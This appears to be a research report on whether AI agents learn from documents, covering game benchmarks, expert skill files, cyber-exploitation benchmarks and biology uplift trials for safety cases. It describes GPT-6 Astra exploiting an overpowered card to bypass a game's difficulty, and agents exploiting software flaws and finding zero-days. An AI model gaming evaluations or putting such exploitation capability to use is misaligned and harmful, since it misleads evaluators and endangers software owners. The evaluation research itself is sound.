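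Epoch acknowledged that the July result relied on one person's recollections for the expert figure, noisy estimates, and a simple harness. In a few informal trials, code execution and more elaborate harnesses made no significant difference.

### Rules, advice and notes

A score on this test mixes three abilities. The agent has to use the rules it was given, turn any expert advice it receives into moves, and, to improve with practice, write advice it can use later.

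EBR-bench provides the least evidence about how agents use rules, because every agent had the rulebook. Without a closed-book run for comparison, we can't tell how much of the score came from reading it. Random play is a poor substitute for that run because a model that had never seen the rules could still read the cards and make sensible guesses.

To test how agents use advice, Epoch gave them a strategy guide with every tactical and strategic tip that one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which Epoch considered a modest gain for something close to an answer key. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow had a larger effect. But Epoch changed its scoring at about the same time, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine.

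The results with the guide also show why "no learning from experience" was never very reassuring about uploaded documents. Someone who gives a model an expert's manual needs it to use the manual's rules and advice, but it doesn't need to write good notes for itself, at least on a short task. In July the models failed to improve through their own notes but gained something from the guide, and working from a guide is much closer to this use.

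### Hint booklets for old adventure games

Infocom, which made text adventures in the 1980s, also sold official hint booklets for them. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 of these games, with and without the complete booklet in context. It measured progress as the percentage of essential puzzles and milestones that the model reached within 500 moves.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
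|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints. The booklets give hints rather than full walkthroughs. For operating a dam in *Zork I*, the successive hints are to turn a bolt, to use a wrench on it, and to make sure the control panel is active. A model still has to find the wrench, work out how to activate the panel, and do everything in a workable order.

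The same booklets barely helped the weakest models, so the ability to use advice varies widely between models. A document that doesn't help one model may still help its successor.

Running out of moves doesn't explain the unfinished games. When the researchers allowed 800 moves, GPT-5's progress with hints rose only from 70.0% to 74.7%. The models struggled partly because they had trouble keeping track of what they had done, even though the whole record stayed in context. In *Wishbringer*, most of them struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, which only required reversing the directions they had followed up.

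The hints are specific to each puzzle, so a model that got further with them didn't necessarily become better at adventure games. Researchers could test whether skill carries over by giving a model the booklet for *Zork I* and having it play *Zork II*. The games are also old and well known, so some of the hints may only have reminded a model of solutions it had read in training.

### Procedure files written by experts

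Companies now package advice for agents in folders that Anthropic calls Agent Skills. Each folder contains written instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested agents with and without such folders on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour, and used a program to check the results. The folders were allowed to explain a method for a class of problems but not to give the answer to the task, and the agent had to notice for itself that a folder was relevant.

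Across 18 combinations of model and harness, expert-written files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, whose scores in Earthborne Rangers had stayed flat in July, improved from 51.5% to 67.3% in one harness.

Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. They were small in software engineering (11.6 points), where models already know most of the standard methods. The gain in cybersecurity was 18.9 points, but it was measured on only seven tasks.

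In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without help, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The expert's file named the method US government hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it. With the file, agents passed 68.5% of the time. Any hydrology textbook covers this method, so it was very probably in the models' training data. The file identified which of the many methods they had learned was right for the task, which is closer to task recognition than to learning a new procedure. This does little to ease concerns about misuse, because agents almost always failed without the file and usually succeeded with it.

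Other gains may come from the scripts. An agent that runs an expert's program needs to understand much less of the method than one that works from instructions. Li and colleagues didn't separate the effects of instructions, examples and code, and they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

The 16.6-point average is also higher than a typical user should expect, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and took their files from the best quarter of those in circulation. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran most of the tasks under less favourable conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to open the expert files, and again when the folder also contained distracting files.

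Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7. Those are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that shortening a long file would improve it. On 13 tasks the files lowered the pass rate, and when the researchers read through examples, they found agents following a correct but laborious textbook method where a simpler one would have worked. An expert would know when to skip the full procedure, but the files rarely included that guidance.

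### Procedure files that models wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own files. In one session, each agent studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Agent | No files | Its own files | Expert's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
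| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Surprisingly, scores fell by 8 to 11 points with these files. It makes sense that the files didn't help, because the model that wrote them had the same weights as the model that read them and had not yet tried the task, so it had little new information to include.

Bad advice accounts for some of the damage. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model's own file stated firmly that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later attempts ran the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's file warned against exactly that assumption. (The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the question was less clear-cut than it looked.)

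Most of the drop is harder to explain. The researchers read a small number of attempts, chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 attempts with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the model never opened the files. An unopened file can't raise or lower the score. Claude sometimes used up the session writing the file before it started the task.

Self-written files did almost no harm in an earlier version of the test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that agents scored an average of 1.3 points lower with them than with no files. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the tasks changed between versions, so the two figures don't show a decline. In both versions, files a model wrote before trying a task were no substitute for an expert's. Neither version tested notes a model writes after trying a task, when it has seen what went wrong, and those are the notes that matter in Earthborne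 Rangers.

### A powerful card and thirteen human players

Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch had people play Earthborne Rangers under nearly the same conditions as the agents. It recruited 15 participants through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Epoch excluded two who dropped out early. Participants earned a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level Epoch labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for 15. The best player reached all 21.

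This is a much better baseline than one person's memory, but it doesn't represent people in general. Some participants already knew the game, all of them were connected to the benchmark's creators or their circle, and people who give up early probably score lower than those who stay.

In September GPT-6 Astra overtook most of them. It got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising the researcher's reports. It exploited one overpowered card to bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had played the card without using it to full effect, though the best human player had found the same trick.

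Epoch AI banned the card, removed it from all the reference material, and published Astra's score from runs without it. Tests on several other leading models showed no significant effect from the ban. Epoch now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

Banning the exploit makes sense in a test of all-round play, but the exploit is at least as informative as the score without it for judging how well a model can use a document. A model that finds the one card in a large set that makes the rest of the game easy has used the reference material very well, and the same skill would be useful to someone looking for a shortcut in a technical manual.

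Astra's high score doesn't prove that it learned through practice, since it might have spotted the card before its first game. To measure learning, Epoch compares the usual run with one in which the agent plays only twice and has to do its best immediately:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of last 2 games, after 8 for practice} \;-\; \text{best of 2 games, with no practice}$$

Taking the better of two games on both sides keeps luck from favouring either. In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. That is about what the original strategy guide added for the July models, although both the models and the scoring had changed since.

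What the agents learned is less certain. They play the same five days each time and have to discover the objectives, so a fact in their notes, such as where to find a mission, would raise the score without making them any better at managing fatigue. If Epoch tested the agents on later days of the campaign with their old notes, a gain would be stronger evidence of skill.

### Poor notes and lost context

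Epoch paid Generality Labs, an independent auditor of benchmarks, to review the first version of the test. The auditor thought the test was well built as a game but argued that it gave models too little help to show how well they could learn. The auditor also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch fixed in August.

| Criticism or suggestion | Epoch's reply |
|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or compaction, to isolate their effect | Added the two-game runs. Turning both off would make the test impractical |
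| Agents leave contradictions in their notes and fill them with anecdotes, so make them reorganise regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of what the test measures |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, found little effect for the cost, and stopped |
| Warn agents before compaction, and time it to fall between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the test |
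| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, to test models as customers use them |

Epoch concedes that its test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. The test's design is reasonable for finding out how an agent performs with minimal help, but it would be wrong for arguing that models can't learn, because a user can easily remind an agent to tidy its notes.

The threshold at which an agent's context is compacted can change its score a lot. Epoch tested compaction at 250,000 tokens and at about 90% of the context window. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals between two and three objectives, as much as the effect of the first strategy guide.

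A model that relies only on its notes can also perform below its ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on puzzle games without instructions, Astra at the highest effort scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI describes an experimental feature of its Codex harness that lets Astra search earlier messages and tool results for details missing from its notes.

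### Keeping everything or writing it down

If notes lose information, an agent might do better by keeping the full record for as long as it fits. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* compares several ways of remembering. Its six sequences of related tasks include fixing issues in one codebase, querying a database whose structure keeps changing, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. A system's gain is how much better it does when it remembers earlier tasks than when it starts each task from scratch.

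In the table, a reward of 0 matches a fixed baseline without memory, and a reward of 1 matches a reference ceiling. Mem0 stores facts and retrieves them later, and ACE keeps a running list of lessons.

| Model | Form of memory | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 0.132 | 0.182 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
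| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 earned the highest reward with plain context and did far worse with the most elaborate memory system, which cost more than three times as much. With Mem0, GPT-5.4 had a larger gain than with plain context but a lower reward, which suggests that it started from a worse position. Gemini, however, did better with a notepad than with plain context.

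All these systems gained something from experience, and they used models older than most of those in the October results. But the rewards are low, and the best system covered only about a fifth of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. There are no human scores yet to show how hard the tasks are.

Gu and colleagues found that a short map of a document helped an agent when the full record of its earlier work didn't. Their map described a document that stayed the same throughout, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. In the poker and database sequences, an agent may not know until later which detail of an earlier round will matter, and by then that detail may already be missing from a summary.

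### From games to real work

Games make good tests of learning because their rules are complete and every attempt starts from the same position and ends with a score. A new employee rarely has any of these advantages, so games are a favourable case for learning, as is a programming language whose code an agent can run.

Success at games has not yet carried over fully to office work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Failure at a game does not reliably predict failure at professional work either. GPT-5.5 took far too much fatigue in Earthborne Rangers, but with an expert's file it passed two thirds of the professional tasks in SkillsBench, which resemble its training much more closely than the game does.

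Training also makes the rapid improvement hard to interpret. Epoch suggested in July that focused training would probably raise scores on such games. By October, according to its summary of another benchmark, leading models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a popular card game that they could barely beat a few months earlier. Public results don't yet show whether Astra became better at reading rulebooks and learning from experience in general, or had simply practised card games more in training.

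For a safety case, how quickly the result changed matters more than why. Less than three months after reporting that agents didn't improve with practice, Epoch decided to ban a card because one of them had played too well. A developer who relied on the July result and planned to retest after a year would have spent most of that year depending on a claim that was no longer true.

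## Evidence from biology and cybersecurity

Most studies of learning from documents use harmless tasks, such as translating Kalamang or playing a card game. Testing whether the results carry over to harmful procedures is harder, because a realistic test could itself spread dangerous knowledge. Cybersecurity researchers avoid much of this problem by having agents attack copies of real software on isolated machines, and several have run the same attacks with and without a document. Biology has very few such comparisons. Its main studies measure what models already know or how much they help people.

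### Known flaws, with and without a description

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner doesn't want. After someone reports one, the developer normally releases a corrected version, or patch, and a short description appears in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Computers that haven't installed the patch remain open to attack. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability is one the developer doesn't yet know about.

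In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 15 one-day flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) with their public descriptions and one (7%) without them. The other nine models exploited none, even with the descriptions. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those with the descriptions, so it wasn't relying on having seen them in training. GPT-4 had five attempts at each flaw, and the 87% includes every flaw it exploited at least once. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time.

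Many public descriptions of vulnerabilities explain the flaw without giving the steps for exploiting it, so GPT-4 had to get the method from its training or from its web search tool. The description provided a fact about one particular system, and GPT-4 mostly supplied the skill. The closest equivalent in the bottling manual is the table of torque values.

The descriptions may also have done more than point to the flaw. Without them, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If it had lacked only the location, it should have exploited most of them. Either the descriptions also contained details that helped with the attack, or GPT-4 had named the right flaw as one guess among several. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended,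 which is not a whole number of flaws.

A year later, in *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested three agents built on GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In their results section, they report a best success rate of 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them, but in their introduction they give 13% as the rate with descriptions. A table in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the study's rates as 10% and 12.5%, or four and five of the 40 flaws. The descriptions could therefore have helped with as few as one extra flaw or as many as about five. Auditors later found problems with how the benchmark judged success.

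One of the three agents did better without the descriptions, because it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application than the one described. The Guarani grammar also lowered a model's score, though probably because the grammar was long.

### Which information helped

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a project's source code and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. At the first of four levels, the agent has only the code. The second adds a short description of the flaw, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the patch.

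GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code and 9.4% when also given the description. Half the descriptions were no longer than 24 words, while the typical project had almost 400,000 lines of code. A description that short can't teach a new skill, but it can greatly narrow a search. Scores rose further at the two highest levels, but *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) points out that those levels give away part of the solution.

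The scoring probably exaggerates how much the description helped. An agent given only the code may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only if its input stops working after one particular flaw is patched. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes triggered other flaws by accident, including some that nobody had reported.

The gain was also smaller on recent flaws. Among the 142 that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one. The gain should shrink like this if descriptions worked partly by helping the model recall reports from its training data. But a gain of three flaws is too small to show whether they did, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between success rates on older and newer flaws for any of the four models they checked.

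More reasoning helped at least as much as more information. On a subset of 300 tasks, all with descriptions, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning, so the lower score was not due to missing documents.

Another test makes it possible to separate finding a flaw from fixing it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a successful patch for 82.3% of 615 flaws when it had the crash log and an input that caused the crash. When it had to find the flaws itself, it found and patched the intended one only 7.6% of the time. But the second score requires the agent to find the same flaw as the benchmark's creators. Opus caused some crash in 24.9% of the tasks, and in 19.2% it went on to write a patch that stopped that crash and passed the project's tests. Once it had found a flaw, it could therefore usually fix it:

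$$\frac{19.2}{24.9} \approx 77\%$$

That is close to 82.3%, although the flaws Opus found itself may have been easier than average. Opus seems to have used the crash evidence to work out where to look, and it could already write the patch.

Information about location also helped most in the web tests of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used 110 flaws in 15 real applications. Telling agents which pages had flaws raised their success rate by up to 22 percentage points. Also telling them the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains.

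The same researchers built eight simulated company networks, in which an agent had to extend its control from one machine to others. Several agents gained little from a map of the network. But GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% with only a starting point to 46.3% with both a map and a list of specific weaknesses, so supplied information can still help a strong model on a hard task.

Even with every hint, GPT-5.5 failed more than half the time. In the failed attempts the researchers examined, agents wasted effort on machines with no weaknesses and didn't follow up useful information they found. More facts about the network wouldn't necessarily fix these problems. A guide to planning a long operation might, but none of these experiments supplied one. The closest test is the handful of cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, where expert procedure files helped.

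### What models can do unaided in late 2026

By 2026, models no longer needed descriptions for many of these tasks. *CyberEvolver* lists a 90% success rate on CVE-Bench for GPT-5.3-Codex, which attempted 34 of the 40 tasks without the descriptions or the source code. The rules differed from those of the original study, but the improvement is far too large to come from that alone. At that success rate, a reference document can add at most ten percentage points.

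Epoch AI found that models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the cyber benchmarks in use in early 2026, which hid a big jump in their ability to exploit security flaws. Newer tests leave room for higher scores. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's training data had included those flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, where a model may have to discover a new one.

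| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 100% to 39% suggests that the original score came partly from memory, although the recent flaws may be harder. Astra also discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) while attempting the recent set. According to OpenAI, expert testers found that Astra could attack well-protected browsers through such flaws, and it meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The version most customers get refuses the more advanced tasks.

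Agents can now find software vulnerabilities with very little information. Those in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were told only the type of flaw and the source files to review. They found two zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google's bug bounty programme. Astra solves 85.4% of that benchmark.

Documents help less as models improve because they usually supply the location of a flaw, which models can increasingly find for themselves. The private database of vulnerabilities that Goemans and colleagues worried about in 2024 would save a model like Astra time, but the model could also build its own list. For the leading models, an inability argument about cyberattacks has largely failed even without uploaded documents, and OpenAI now relies on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Documents still matter for weaker models and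 for tasks at the edge of what the best models can do, such as FrontierCyber's elite challenges.

### Reading and correcting laboratory protocols

In biology, reference material includes protocols, the written procedures for experiments. Two benchmarks test models on ordinary research protocols. LAB-Bench (Laurent et al., 2024) includes questions based on published protocols to which the researchers added mistakes. The model reads the faulty version, is told that the experiment went wrong, and chooses the change that would fix it. BioProBench (2025) draws on about 27,000 protocols. Its tasks include answering questions about a protocol, putting shuffled steps back in order, correcting errors, and writing a protocol from a short request.

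Most of these tasks don't test learning from a text. The error questions use a document that contains a mistake, so a model that relied on the document would fail them. Finding the mistake requires prior knowledge of how such experiments normally work, and so does reordering shuffled steps. Writing a protocol from a request is close to a closed-book test. Only the comprehension questions can be answered from the text, and many of those require little more than look-up.

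A test of learning would instead alter a harmless protocol in a way that still worked, and check whether the model followed the change.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts wrote them to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The test supplies no manual, so it measures what a model retained from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation based on it.

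The virology result also matters here because a model can get more out of an incomplete protocol if it already has much of the practical knowledge the author left out. But answering an expert's well-framed question is easier than helping a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

One biology study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), did compare closed-book with open-book answers. The researchers filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models knew little about the removed topics, and long fine-tuning on such text restored much less of that knowledge than it did in models with other safeguards. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well with the abstract in context, so keeping knowledge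 out of training doesn't stop a model from using it once someone supplies it. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test measures look-up and doesn't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar procedure. They add that a person who could find such a passage could also read it without the model. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, prevented correct answers even with the abstract in context, but no safeguard withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

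### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on practical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no protocols. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block sensitive biology questions.

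The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On its own, this is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

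The group with models did better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a fairly large one.

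Records of participants' activity help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task. Participants with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

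The trial comes close to the comparison that matters for a safety case, between readers with and without a model, though it doesn't measure a model learning from a text. Both groups could use the same published protocols and videos. But participants had to find these sources themselves, and beginners may find it hard to judge sources written for professionals. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if both groups started with one complete manual.

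Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models. The laboratory participants may have had the same trouble, and they also had to do the work with their hands, which benchmark scores don't reflect.

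### Know-how that papers leave out

Many biosecurity researchers attribute such gaps to tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually passed on through practice or demonstration. The idea comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

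For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was in print, but no laboratory got a laser working from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but hadn't built it wasn't enough. Builders often didn't know which details of their own laser mattered, so they couldn't have put them all in a paper even if they had wanted to.

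Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and concluded that the work depended on judgement built over years of practice alongside experienced colleagues. They argued that if everyone stopped designing such weapons, part of the ability could be lost even though the documents survived. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case from the history of biological weapons programmes. Some programmes had money, trained staff and written procedures but still struggled, partly because secrecy separated people who needed to learn from one another.

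Applied to language models, the argument is that a document leaves out part of the skill, so a model that has only read it can't supply the rest. This is plausible, but Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: know-how that people could write down but haven't, know-how that resides in the body, and know-how that comes from belonging to a community. The laser builders lacked some know-how of the first kind, which rivals had sometimes withheld on purpose. That kind stops being tacit once someone records it, but describing a bodily skill such as a steady hand doesn't pass it on, and a model can't give it to its user.

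One reply to the argument is that people have recorded a great deal of know-how since Collins studied laboratories that depended on journals, letters and visits. A beginner now has videos, discussion forums and detailed online protocols. In the Active Site trial, more than half the participants without language models learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Hong and colleagues accept that this challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge. But very few people completed all three central tasks, so recorded know-how was not enough for most beginners to do all the work.

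A second reply is that models already have related know-how and can fill in what an author left out. The virology scores support this, as do the plausible sentences Gemini built from a Kalamang word list. The trial is a useful check because the researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the virology test and on protocol questions, yet completed work didn't clearly rise. The models may have lacked what the novices needed, or the novices may not have known how to ask for it.

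The third reply is that feedback can replace instruction. Someone who can see whether each attempt worked needs less explanation beforehand, as Qwen3-Max did once it could run its Cangjie code. This reply is much weaker when feedback is slow or vague. Participants in the trial could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they had time for only a limited number of attempts in eight weeks, and they couldn't tell from a failed sample which step had gone wrong.

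The weapons programmes in the historical cases were few, secretive and sometimes badly managed, so it is difficult to separate missing know-how from other reasons for failure. None of them had an assistant that could answer questions at any hour. These cases are good evidence that documents alone have often been insufficient, but they can't show how much a model would change that.

### When results from harmless tasks carry over

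The studies of benign tasks suggest that a model can turn a document into working skill when the text is complete, the steps can be put into words, feedback comes quickly, and mistakes have minor consequences. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so they are an inference from many separate results. Still, they explain much of the difference between biology and cybersecurity.

Attacking a copy of a program meets all four. The source code, where it is available, describes the program more completely than any manual describes a machine. Every action the agent takes is text. A crash shows up at once, and a failed attempt costs only computing time. That makes retrying very effective. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, as GPT-4's did in the 2024 study, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

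$$1 - 0.6^{5} \approx 92\%$$

Fang and colleagues observed a slightly lower figure, 87%, as one would expect if some flaws are harder than others. The findings on programming languages and documentation should therefore carry over well to this kind of work.

They carry over less well to a live network that somebody is defending. The network's owner may not have documented it fully, and a mistake can alert the defenders. In the simulated networks of *AgentCyberRange*, agents repeatedly set off decoy systems and left warnings in the logs, which could have ended a real attack. But they adapted quickly when antivirus software removed their files, so they still learned from each setback. An agent can make more mistakes when defenders monitor the network less closely.

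Biology done on a computer meets some of the conditions because its inputs and answers are text, and a program can check some of the answers quickly. But a plan that looks right on screen may still fail in the laboratory for reasons that can't be detected on the computer. The large gains novices made on digital benchmarks are therefore good evidence about digital tasks but much weaker evidence about physical ones.

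Laboratory work meets the conditions poorly. Published protocols assume a trained reader, and some steps depend on touch or on judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Results can take days, and one mistake can ruin a week's work. The modest effects in the Active Site trial are roughly what one would expect given these difficulties, but the difficulties are not a permanent barrier. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because it comes from mid-2025 models and from novices with four hours' training in using them. The result also doesn't cover laboratories where machines do part of the handling, which would reduce the need for manual skill.

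Researchers could study this safely using a harmless, unpublished laboratory method. One group of novices would get a complete write-up of the method, a second would get the write-up and a current model, and a third would get only the model. Comparing the groups would show how much the write-up adds, how much the model adds, and whether the model makes better use of the write-up than a novice does alone.
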